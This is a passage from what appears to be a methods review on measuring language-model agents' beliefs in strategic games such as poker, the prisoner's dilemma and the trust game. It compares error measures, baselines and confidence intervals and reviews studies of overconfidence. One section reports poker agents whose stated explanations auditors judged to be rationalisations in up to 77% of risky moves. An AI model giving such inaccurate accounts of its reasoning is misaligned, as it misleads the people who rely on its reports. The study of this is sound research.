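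Averaging signed errors can make an inaccurate agent look accurate, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose an agent meets one opponent that cooperates 20% of the time and another that cooperates 80% of the time, and estimates 50% for both. Its signed errors are +0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero, but its mean absolute error is 0.3. The mean absolute error would also be 0.3 if the agent had overestimated both opponents by 0.3, so an auditor has to report both the mean signed error and the mean absolute error. It also makes little sense to average an agent's error about its opponent with its error about itself, because the result would not measure either one.

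Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, proposes a signed error called the "Calibration Gap" as a standard measure. He gave 24 models a questionnaire about their altruism and compared the results with their choices in 17 scenarios, each with a selfish option and a generous one. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the generous option 65.6% of the time, a gap of +11.9 percentage points. He classes any gap of more than 15 points in either direction as severe. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated itself by 17 points, yet the paper also lists it among the well-calibrated models, which is an easy mistake to make if low values of a signed measure are taken as good.

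*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a signed error to score agents' beliefs about other players. In its public goods game, each agent forecast the average share of their wealth that the others would contribute, then chose its own share. The "Belief Error" is the forecast minus the others' actual average, and the "Strategic Deviation" is the agent's own contribution minus its forecast. Suppose an agent expects the others to contribute 55% on average, but they contribute 40% and so does the agent. Its belief error is +15 points and its strategic deviation is −15. Because the two cancel out, the agent's contribution matches the others' average, and someone who saw only the contributions would miss both.

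### Squared errors and the Brier score

Squaring the errors gives more weight to large mistakes. The agent's error about itself is twice its error about its opponent, but its squared error is four times as large, 0.09 against 0.0225. Xie and colleagues report the mean squared error, the average of such squares, when the opponent's program supplies the true probability of each move.

If the auditor has only the moves, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. This is the quadratic scoring rule turned round, so that a lower score is better. If the agent forecasts 0.75 before every round, it misses by 0.25 in the 12 rounds of cooperation and by 0.75 in the 8 defections:

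Brier score = 0.6 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.2625

As with the quadratic rule, only part of this score depends on the forecast. The variation in the opponent's moves contributes 0.24, and the agent's squared error contributes 0.0225. If the moves follow no pattern, even an agent that always forecasts 0.60 will score 0.24, whereas a perfect forecaster would score 0 against an opponent that always cooperates. A difference in Brier scores between two games may therefore reflect the opponents rather than the agents' judgement.

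Absolute error works for comparing rates but not for grading forecasts of single moves, where it rewards exaggeration, as the simpler payment rule does. Against the opponent that cooperates in 60% of rounds, a constant forecast of 0.60 has an average absolute error of 0.48, while a constant forecast of 1 has an average error of 0.40.

### Beliefs about several options

When a belief covers more than two options, the auditor can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each option's stated and actual probabilities. With two options it equals the absolute error, so it is again 0.15 for the agent's belief about its opponent.

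In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a language model watches a game of rock-paper-scissors and matches each player to the closest strategy on a list. One player had chosen rock 62% of the time, paper 22% and scissors 16%, and the model matched this player to a strategy with rates of 50%, 25% and 25%. The total variation distance between the two is (0.12 + 0.03 + 0.09) / 2, or 0.12. Another strategy on the list, with rates of one half, one third and one sixth, is also exactly 0.12 away. The model's choice is closer only if the differences are squared before adding, so whether it was the best answer or tied for best depends on the measure.

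Total variation distance also treats all wrong options as equally wrong. An agent playing against tit-for-tat gets the worst possible distance, 1, whether it is certain that it faces grim trigger or certain that it faces a constant defector. Mistaking tit-for-tat for grim trigger may do no harm as long as both players cooperate, but weighing errors by their consequences requires the payoffs as well as the probabilities.

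A cruder alternative is to check whether the option the agent thinks most likely is the true one. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* reports that, in its Werewolf games, the agents' top candidate was right in 69% of the decisions tested, and one of their top two was right in 83%. This check is easy to understand, but it counts a correct guess the same whether the agent gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.9.

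### Correlation across agents or traits

Researchers studying many agents can test whether those that claim to cooperate more really do, usually with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if claims and behaviour put the agents in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. Suppose five agents cooperate in 10%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 60% of rounds, and each claims 30 points more than its true rate. The correlation is 1, although every claim is wrong. If all five instead cooperate in 58% to 62% of rounds and each claim is within three points of the truth, the correlation may still be close to zero, because small errors can change the order.

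Mannekote and colleagues found a perfect correlation alongside a large error. They asked three models how many dollars people with different levels of openness, a personality trait, would send in the trust game. They then had the models play the game as 50 invented people. All three models ranked the levels correctly, giving a correlation of 1.00. But their estimates of how much of the variation in transfers openness explained were off by 0.54 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models generally overestimated such effects when asked in dollars.

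A perfect correlation is also less impressive when there are few items to rank. With two items, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and every correlation that Mannekote and colleagues report for US citizenship is one or the other. With three items, a random order has a one in six chance of matching perfectly.

Choosing which measure to correlate can also inflate the result. Wang and colleagues correlate their poker agents' ratings of each opponent, for traits such as aggressiveness, with measures of how that opponent played. In their detailed breakdown, they report only the most strongly correlated measure from a list set beforehand. If five independent measures had no real connection to the trait, at least one would still reach the usual 5% significance level about 23% of the time.

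### From a 1 to 7 rating to a frequency

Calculating a signed error requires both values to be on the same scale, so if the agent answers with a rating, the rating has to be converted first. Andric converts ratings from 1 to 7 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. The models' average rating of 5.65 becomes 77.5%. But each rating could just as well stand for the middle of one of seven equal bands, so that 1 becomes about 7% and 7 becomes about 93%. The average then becomes 73.6%, and the gap shrinks from 11.9 percentage points to 8.

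It isn't clear that any such formula is right. Strong agreement with a statement about caring for others is not a claim to choose the generous option every time. The behavioural score also depends on the scenarios, because easier sacrifices would probably produce more generous choices and a smaller gap, even if the models stayed the same. Rank correlation avoids part of this problem, because any formula that preserves the order of the ratings gives the same result. For a claim about the size or direction of the gap, it is better to ask for a frequency, such as "In how many of the 20 rounds did you cooperate?"

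### Calibration error

Calibration tests whether events happen as often as the agent's probabilities imply. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability. For each bin, the auditor takes the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. If the agent forecasts 0.75 in all 20 rounds, every forecast falls in the same bin, and the calibration error is 0.15.

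The number of bins is a free choice, and it can change the calibration error. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) uses ten equal bins, while *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses eight. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.55 chance of cooperation in each of ten rounds, and the opponent cooperates in four. In another ten rounds, the agent forecasts 0.62 and the opponent cooperates in eight. With ten bins, the two forecasts fall into separate bins with errors of 0.15 and 0.18, so the calibration error is their average, 0.165. With eight bins, both forecasts fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.625. The average forecast there is 0.585 and the cooperation rate is 0.60, so the error is 0.015.

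Small samples also inflate calibration error, because with only a few rounds in each bin, the share of cooperative moves will differ by chance from even a perfect forecast. A low calibration error is weak evidence of skill. An agent that always forecasts 0.60 for an opponent that cooperates in 60% of rounds is perfectly calibrated, even if it has missed an obvious pattern in the opponent's moves. A low error also doesn't show whether the agent revised its beliefs by the right amount as evidence arrived, which Sobotka and colleagues test separately with a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

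An auditor also has to check what the confidence refers to. In Liu and colleagues' stag hunt, agents gave a confidence with each move. The calibration error compares that confidence with how often the move matched the group's outcome. A move matched if it was stag when the group succeeded or hare when the group failed. Liu and colleagues call this match "alignment" rather than accuracy, because the game has no independent right answer for a move.

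### Similar names for different measures

Published measures with similar names often compare different things. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a "value-action gap" occurs when a participant attacks the target it considers most likely to be secured. This compares a belief with an action, whereas *Mind the Value-Action Gap* tests professed values. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues define the "belief-action gap" as a form of regret, the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its estimated belief. This gap can be zero even when the belief is completely wrong. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scores an agent's "opponent alignment" in a public goods game with the same formula as the alignment score, but uses no stated belief and instead compares one player's contribution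 with the other's previous contribution.

| Published name | Source | What it compares | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration Gap | Andric | Self-description and own choices | Signed error |
| Belief Error | Hu and colleagues | Forecast and others' actual contributions | Signed error |
| Belief-behavior consistency | Mannekote and colleagues | Forecast and own role-played transfers | Rank correlation and error in effect size, or mean absolute error |
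| Alignment Distance | *Mind the Value-Action Gap* | Stated values and chosen actions | Absolute differences |
| Value-action gap | *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* | Stated belief and action | Yes or no |
| Belief-action gap | Okcu and colleagues | Estimated belief and action | Expected value lost |
| Opponent alignment | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | Own move and opponent's previous move | Match, or 1 minus the absolute difference |

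The Calibration Gap and the Belief Error come closest to a general continuous measure of the belief-behaviour gap. Subtracting the absolute value of either, on a 0 to 1 scale, from 1 would give the alignment score.

### What would a guess have scored?

An alignment score of 0.85 sounds good, but an agent that knew nothing about the game and answered 0.5 to every question would have done better:

| Measure | Agent on its opponent | Agent on itself | Constant guess of 0.5, in either case |
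|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Alignment score | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Squared error | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.2625 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A guess of 0.5 always has an alignment score of at least 0.5, and it averages 0.75 if the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An auditor therefore needs to score a constant guess on the same rounds and report it next to the agent's result. For example, after Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on records of play, its mean squared error in predicting opponents fell from 0.168 to 0.131 on six test matches, but a constant guess of 0.5 had a lower error of 0.052.

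They also use a harder baseline, which forecasts each move from the opponent's past moves. It adds one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the count, so after three cooperations in four rounds it forecasts a 4/6, or 0.67, chance of cooperation. An agent that beats 0.5 but not this baseline may have learned no more about its opponent than counting moves would reveal.

For yes/no answers, the baseline is a player that always gives the same answer. Two models in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* gave the label "correct" to every statement they saw. They scored 50%, because half of the 20 statements were true. If 17 had been true, they would have scored 85% with the same answers.

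A constant forecast of 0.5 isn't always the right baseline. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a chess variant in which players can secretly change which of their pieces is royal. Each turn, the model gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Its Brier score for the pieces it captured averaged 0.1445, better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. But most pieces are not royal, and a baseline that spread its probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces scored 0.0203, about seven times better than the model. Nearly all of the difference came from captures the model made with high confidence, which the average score alone wouldn't have shown. Only 1 of 62 such captures, over two batches of games, took the royal piece. Joshi cautions that exposed pieces are less likely to be royal, and the even-spread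 baseline doesn't adjust for that.

### How much of the gap is chance?

If the agent's answers describe the 20 rounds just played, there is no sampling error, and both answers are wrong. If they describe how the players tend to behave, the 20 rounds are only a sample. Assuming the rounds are independent, the standard error for a rate of either 0.60 or 0.40 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 0.11. The error about the opponent, 0.15, is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, since an opponent with a true rate of 0.75 would cooperate 12 times or fewer in about 10% of matches. The agent's error about itself, 0.30, is about 2.7 standard errors. A player with a true rate of 0.70 would cooperate 8 times or fewer in only about 0.5% of matches.

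Published cut-offs don't always allow for this noise. Andric calls a model well-calibrated if its gap is within 5 points, but each model's behavioural score is based on 51 answers, which gives a standard error of nearly 7 points even if the answers are independent. They probably aren't independent, because they come from 17 scenarios that each model answered three times.

Rounds of a repeated game are rarely independent, because players react to earlier moves, and this can make the standard error much larger. Suppose an auditor has 20 matches of 50 rounds, and the errors in any two rounds of the same match have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be with independent rounds. The 1,000 rounds give only about as much information as 170 independent ones, and a confidence interval calculated as if all the rounds were independent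 is less than half as wide as it should be.

The usual remedy is to resample whole matches, a form of bootstrapping. The auditor draws 20 matches at random from the original 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then calculates the average error for the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Because the rounds of a match stay together, the interval reflects any dependence between them. Okcu and colleagues do the same for agents moving through a grid, resampling 95 paths rather than the 1,276 decisions along them.

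When two versions of an agent forecast the same matches, the auditor should repeatedly draw the same matches for both and calculate the difference in their errors each time. Variation in match difficulty then largely cancels out. Xie and colleagues did this with 60 matches to compare two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. One version's mean squared error was 0.0156 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0107 to 0.0205.

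Another way to handle the dependence is to average each model's answers into a single score, as Andric did before testing the 24 scores. Hu and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that gives each game session its own baseline.

Resampling can't make up for having too few matches. With a single match, every draw returns that match, and the interval has no width. Xie and colleagues gave no intervals for the mean squared errors in a pilot with six matches, one for each combination of role and opponent. Even with many matches, the interval applies only to the model and prompts tested. A reworded question or a second training run could shift the result outside the interval.

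## Do agents overestimate or underestimate their opponents?

An agent can overestimate how often its opponent cooperates, how strong its opponent's cards are, or its own knowledge of either. These errors don't have to go together. A poker player may overestimate the strength of an opponent's cards and still underestimate how often that opponent bluffs. A study can therefore show the direction of error only for the quantity it measured, and only if it reports signed errors or something equivalent. Some of the most detailed studies of language models instead report squared errors or rank correlations, which don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated their opponents.

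### Forecasting an opponent that learns

The hardest opponents in the hide-and-seek games of Xie and colleagues are three programs that learn. The first estimates how often the agent chooses each hiding place. The second models the agent as a simple learner like the first program and predicts what such a learner would do. The third uses both models of the agent and adjusts their weights as evidence comes in. In every round, each program calculates an exact probability that the agent will choose a given place, and uses it to set the probability of its own move. If a program is hiding and estimates a 70% chance that the agent will look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so an agent that knew this estimate should look on the right.

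In each round, the auditor can check the agent's answers to two questions: what the opponent believes about the agent, and how likely the opponent is to make each move. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 both questions. They showed it the moves from 24 recorded ten-round matches without telling it what kind of opponent it faced, and scored 216 answers to each question, leaving out the first rounds. The answers about the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, while a constant guess of one half scored 0.013. In root-mean-square terms, GPT-5.4 was off by about 16 percentage points and the constant guess by about 11. The constant guess did well because the opponents were programs whose estimates of what the agent would do were seldom far from one half.

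Thinking about the opponent's belief didn't clearly help GPT-5.4 predict the opponent's move. Its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.059 when it also reported the opponent's belief and 0.064 when it didn't. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.015 to 0.008. The specially trained predictor described earlier scored 0.019 on the same observations.

Two further experiments help to locate the weakness. In one, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the program's exact rules and starting state and had it carry its own calculations forward from round to round. Its move probabilities were within 0.001 of the truth in 52 of 54 decisions, so it could do the arithmetic. In the other, they replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one, again for 54 decisions, from six matches:

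| Measure | With its own estimate | With the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the forecast | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Moves that were the best available | 67% | 96% |

The true belief also cut regret, computed from the program's real move probabilities, by 0.19 points per decision in a game where a player wins or loses 1 point each round. When Xie and colleagues instead supplied beliefs taken from other matches, regret was 0.30 points higher than with the true ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from having another number in the prompt. However, using a correct belief in this game takes only one step of reasoning, since a hider avoids the place where it expects the agent to look.

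Qwen2.5-7B also made much better forecasts with information about the opponent than without it. After training on true move probabilities, its mean squared error on 60 new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the 0.059 of a constant guess. But the prompts described the opponent's type and settings, and removing this description on another 60 matches raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description left out of half the examples made the error on prompts without it about a third lower than further training that always included it. Forecasts improved for the two more complex learning opponents but got worse for the simplest one.

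Another version of Qwen2.5-7B made inaccurate forecasts even though its answers were almost always consistent with one another. Xie and colleagues rewarded it for accurate forecasts and for replies and moves that followed from them. In 120 test matches, each step followed from the one before at least 99% of the time. But the forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess (a mean squared error of 0.117, against 0.078) and tended to be higher when the true probability was lower (a correlation of −0.21).

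These squared errors can't show whether the models overestimate their opponents. In hide-and-seek, overestimating the chance of a move to the left is the same as underestimating the chance of a move to the right, and neither place is better in itself. It would be more useful to test whether a model's forecasts are too far from one half or too close to it, which would show whether the model thinks its opponents are more or less predictable than they are.

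### Profiles of poker players

Wang and colleagues asked more broadly what kind of player each opponent was. Six models (GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok-3-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick) played 50 matches of 30 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine private cards with shared ones. The tables also included five programs with fixed styles, such as one that entered few pots and rarely raised, and another that bet heavily with almost any hand. The models didn't know which opponents were programs.

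Each explanation a model gave before a move covered the strength of its hand, the risk it was taking and its goal. After each hand, the model updated its profiles of the other players, which scored five traits from 0 to 1: aggressiveness, risk tolerance, bluffing frequency, tendency to call bets, and tendency to stay in until the players show their cards. Language models acting as auditors and a checker that applied fixed rules provided an outside view.

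The auditors judged 31% of explanations to be likely rationalisations before any shared cards appeared, and 61% to 65% at each later stage. For the riskiest moves, the figure was 77%. Across all 2,427 explanations, the auditors flagged 43% and the rule-based checker flagged 21%.

The models were fairly good at ranking opponents by aggressiveness. For four of the six models, aggressiveness scores correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 with how often opponents raised, and for the other two they correlated at −0.9 with how often opponents folded. Scores for opponents' tendency to stay in until the end were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave higher scores for this trait to players that folded more (a correlation of 0.8), the reverse of what one would expect.

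These correlations come from very small samples. Their published significance levels fit rankings of only five players, presumably the five programs. A random ranking of five players would give a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, in 10 of the 120 possible orders, or about 8% of the time. The broad agreement among the six models about aggressiveness is therefore more convincing than any single correlation.

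The profiles also cannot show whether a model generally overestimates its opponents. Wang and colleagues count a player as overestimated if the model ranks it higher on a trait than its measured play warrants. But a model that ranks one player too high must rank another too low, so the errors in rank always average zero. The scores are hard to interpret too, because the software let each trait score change by no more than 0.05 per hand. Even with decisive evidence, a model would have needed ten hands to move a score from 0.5 to 1.

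To test whether the profiles affected play, Wang and colleagues altered one trait and had the models make the same decisions again. A score of 0.5, for example, became either 0.92 or 0.08, with no other change to the prompt. On average, the models' moves differed from the original ones in 26% of decisions when the altered trait was aggressiveness and in 27% when it was risk tolerance. The researchers conclude that profiles influence decisions. But the models also changed many of their moves when nothing had been altered:

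| Model | Moves that changed with the same profile | Moves that changed with altered aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Grok-3-mini | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 27.3% |

The figures average the tests that raised the score and the tests that lowered it, with 50 runs of each per model. Only Llama 4 Maverick changed noticeably more moves when its profiles were altered. Wang and colleagues accept that the two rates are similar, but argue that the altered profiles pushed play in the expected direction 89% of the time. The overall shares of moves don't fit that claim well, because opposite changes to the scores should have had opposite effects if the models were relying on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 percentage points less often when its opponents'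 aggressiveness scores were raised and 4.8 points less often when they were lowered. The folding rates of Grok-3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also moved in the same direction under both changes.

The same six models also served as the auditors. Wang and colleagues found that most pairs of auditors agreed moderately to highly when scoring explanations from 1 to 5. In general, the auditors agreed most on simple labels, less on rankings and least on exact scores. When they judged profiles, their labels of "overestimate", "underestimate" or "matched" were correct 95% to almost 100% of the time. But the prompt gave them the profile scores, the measured values and the rule for comparing them, so they only had to compare two rankings, which a few lines of code could do. They were less accurate at judging the size of the mismatch, and the correlation between an auditor's score and the measured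 mismatch ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-32B to 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Agreement among auditors doesn't show that they are right, especially when the same models are both players and judges. Their scores for explanations correlated only weakly with the rule-based checker, at 0.29 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues print the same six correlations for a stricter version of the checker but describe the stricter results as lower, so it isn't clear which version the figures belong to.

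### Hidden cards, pieces and roles

Beliefs about an opponent's cards are easier to check than beliefs about its character, because the auditor can calculate a reference posterior. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, calculated two such posteriors for two-player poker. The card-only posterior is based on which hands the opponent could hold given the cards. The strategy-aware posterior also uses the opponent's actions, since a player who raises is usually more likely to have a good hand.

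The 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama-3.1-70B were closer to the card-only version than to the other, by 0.014 on a 0-to-1 measure of the distance between probability distributions. The difference is small, but its 95% interval, from 0.011 to 0.017, excludes zero. The model gave a "trash" hand a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference, so it greatly overestimated the chance that its opponent held something better.

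Ilanyan and Jain found that the model's updates were three to six times too large, even though its beliefs stayed near the card-only version. Both findings can be true because the updates were almost unrelated to the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The model changed its belief by roughly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak, and these changes did little to bring it closer to the strategy-aware answer.

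The chess variant tested by Joshi, where the royal piece is secret and can change, shows overconfidence more directly. As noted earlier, only 1 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 62 high-confidence captures took the royal piece: none of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second. The model had put the chance at 50% or more each time, so about 31 or more should have succeeded if its confidence had been justified. Other models did better:

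| Model | High-confidence captures | Took the royal piece | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (1.6%) | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14.3%) | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 4,096-token limit | 24 | 7 (29.2%) | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 16,384-token limit | 10 | 4 (40.0%) | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50.0%) | 21.5% to 78.5% |

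Most models had so few captures that the order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro could even fit an agent whose confidence was about right.

Joshi also tested a program with full access to the game's internal state, but even that didn't reliably predict the royal piece better than an even spread of probability over the opponent's pieces. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mistake was therefore claiming to have identified the piece, rather than failing to identify it. The reasonable answer was a low probability for every piece. The problem extended beyond captures, since in both batches the beliefs it stated each turn were worse than an even spread once the royal piece could have changed.

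The errors may come more from this model than from the game. Joshi notes that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration of 15 models in a separate benchmark. He counters that general overconfidence would affect all the model's beliefs, whereas about 99% of its excess error at captures came from beliefs held with high confidence. But squared error penalises confident mistakes most heavily, so a model that was overconfident about everything could show the same concentration.

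*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) provides evidence that agents are not generally overconfident. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which a crew tries to identify impostors who are secretly killing its members. Mirakhor asked agents for their beliefs at fixed points during the crew's meetings and reports that these beliefs were well calibrated. Crew members can see where others go and question their alibis, whereas Joshi's agents had little evidence to use. But Mirakhor's calibration charts pool the crew members' beliefs, so some models could be overconfident and others underconfident despite the good overall result.

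An agent's stated confidence sometimes has to be converted before it can be read as a belief about its opponents. Liu and colleagues ran a repeated stag hunt with seven models, in which agents gave a confidence with each choice. If that confidence means the chance that the choice will suit the group's outcome, an agent that chooses stag with a confidence of 0.9 expects enough others to join in, while one that chooses hare with the same confidence expects too few to. To find out whether agents are too optimistic about each other, the auditor has to subtract the confidence from 1 whenever the choice is hare.

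The software also reversed the public choices of some agents but left their confidence unchanged, so an agent that chose stag with a confidence of 0.9 appeared to have chosen hare with a confidence of 0.9. In groups of five that needed three stags, when the software reversed the choices of four agents, the original choices would have succeeded in 78% of rounds, but the public choices succeeded in only 12%. The agents didn't know that anyone's choice had been reversed, and most games lasted four rounds or fewer, which may explain why they seem too optimistic.

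### Promises and past behaviour

The clearest evidence on whether agents overestimate or underestimate their opponents comes from people's promises. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 students who each played a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma with five GPT-4o agents, for six rounds per agent. The students could talk with the agent before each round. Eight open-weight models then forecast what the students would do, as observers with no stake in the game.

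When students announced a choice, 96% of the time they said they would cooperate, and they defected after 27.6% of these statements. What students said helped predict their choices, but their earlier moves were more useful. Given one round in which a student cooperated and another in which a student defected, a model using only earlier moves rated cooperation as more likely in the correct round 80% of the time, compared with 70% using only dialogue and 79% using both.

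The models still relied heavily on the dialogue. In rounds with an announcement, their overall accuracy was 73% when they saw only the earlier moves in that game and 74% when they also saw the current round's conversation. But adding the conversation raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when students kept their word and lowered it from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, such as cooperating after a series of defections. From the earlier moves alone, the models underestimated how often students would do what they said, giving it a 13% chance. With the conversation included, the models overestimated it, at 69%. The students kept their word 40% of the time, with a 95% interval from 25% to 58%.

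Zhang and colleagues also inserted a sentence promising cooperation into conversations that contained no such promise. On average, this changed the forecasts 1.34 times as much as reversing the student's previous move in the record. But the students' actual choices were only about a third as strongly linked to a promise to cooperate as to their previous move. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure measures the effect of changing a prompt, while the second is a correlation.

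The researchers then tried to make the models less trusting. They added either the earlier conversations or a list that paired what the student had said in each round with what the student then did:

| Forecast | Without earlier dialogue | With earlier dialogue | With the paired list | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping a promise to do something new | 69% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
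| Chance of cooperating after breaking an earlier promise | 60% | 49% | 40% | 29% |

The list worked better, probably because the models no longer had to match promises to moves themselves. But they still overestimated cooperation by students who had already broken a promise.

Opposite errors also almost cancelled out across five GPT-4o agents with different personalities, leaving an average error of −0.1 percentage points. Students cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6% of rounds, but the models forecast 64.5%, an underestimate of about 6 points. With the extraverted agent, students cooperated in only 54.5% of rounds, while the models forecast 63.1%, an overestimate of almost 9 points.

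Zhang and colleagues ran the models in Chinese with their reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering might do better. Players might also make different forecasts from observers, as GPT-4 did in the coordination game described earlier.

### Is there a general direction?

The evidence doesn't show that language models generally overestimate or underestimate their opponents. In the promise study, the direction of the error depended on what the models knew and whom the students were playing. In poker, Llama-3.1-70B overestimated the strength of its opponent's hand, but we can't infer from this whether it would expect too much cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

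The choice of opponents can also make an agent look biased in one direction. A model that estimates a 50% chance of cooperation for every opponent, like the agent in the earlier example, will look too trusting if an auditor tests it mainly against defectors and too suspicious if the opponents are mainly cooperators. An audit should therefore include opponents that cooperate more than the agent usually expects and others that cooperate less. If the agent overestimates cooperation in both groups, it probably has a general bias.

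Overconfidence is a better candidate for a common tendency, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was extremely overconfident, Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few confident captures to judge, and Mirakhor found good calibration across a much larger set of games. The studies also tested different models in different games, so their results can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the model. Separating them would require testing the same models, with the same kinds of question, in several of these games.

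## Do agents describe their own behaviour correctly?

An agent can forecast its next move, describe its strategy or rate its character, and it can get one of these right while getting the others wrong. An agent playing grim trigger against an opponent that has never defected would be right to predict that it will cooperate in the next round, but wrong to say that it plays tit-for-tat or to rate itself as highly forgiving, because a single defection by the opponent would end its cooperation for good. A tit-for-tat player may know its rule exactly and still mispredict its move five rounds ahead, since that move depends on what the opponent does in the meantime. An agent that cooperates in 80% of rounds can fairly call itself cooperative without knowing when it will defect.

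### Forecasts in the trust game

An agent usually has to predict its opponent's moves to forecast its own. Mannekote and colleagues avoided this by fixing the partner's behaviour in advance. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, all released in 2024, took the sender's role in a six-round trust game. Each model played as an invented person who received $10 at the start of each round. One partner returned $1 every time, another $3 and a third $5, or everything it had received if that was less. The researchers asked the model how much it would send in each round and compared its answer with the amount it sent.

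For most combinations of model and partner, the average error grew almost steadily from the first round to the sixth. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose error stayed flat or fell slightly with the $3 and $5 partners. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that models forecast their own actions less accurately over longer horizons.

Their description is ambiguous, because they also write that the model made each forecast just before playing the round, and the forecasting prompt presents that round as the current one. If so, the later forecasts were made no further ahead than the first, and the growing error shows only that later rounds were harder to forecast.

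The two prompts also contained different information. The forecasting prompt described the partner's rule but left out earlier moves, while the playing prompt listed earlier moves but left out the rule. By round 6, the playing model had seen five rounds of history that the forecasting model had not. Some of the error may therefore come from the prompts rather than from poor self-knowledge. Asking for the forecast in a copy of the game would avoid this problem.

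The forecasts were also erratic from round to round. In one published example, the model forecast that it would send the $1 partner nothing in round 1, $3 in rounds 2 and 3, and nothing again in round 4. It justified the first forecast by citing the partner's consistent record of returning $1, although the game had not started. No whole-dollar transfer to this partner can make a profit, so a sender who cared only about money would have no reason to vary the amount.

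In a separate experiment with single-round games, Mannekote and colleagues tested whether reminding a model of its beliefs would make its play match them. They first asked each model to rank groups of people, such as age groups, by how trusting they are. The model then played the game as members of those groups. Its prompt contained no ranking, the model's own ranking, or one that the researchers had altered. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's play and the ranking in its prompt, except in the first row, where the prompt had no ranking and play is compared with the model's own.

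| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The reminder improved agreement in both Llama models but eliminated it in Gemma. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that imposed beliefs generally undermine consistency. But a model that ignored the imposed ranking would also produce lower correlations. The slightly altered rankings correlated with the originals at 0.80, and the heavily altered ones at 0.20. If Llama 3.1 70B had kept playing as before, its correlations would have been about 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The actual figures, 0.30 and 0.20, are close to these, so the imposed rankings may have had little effect on it.

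### Strategies announced in the prisoner's dilemma

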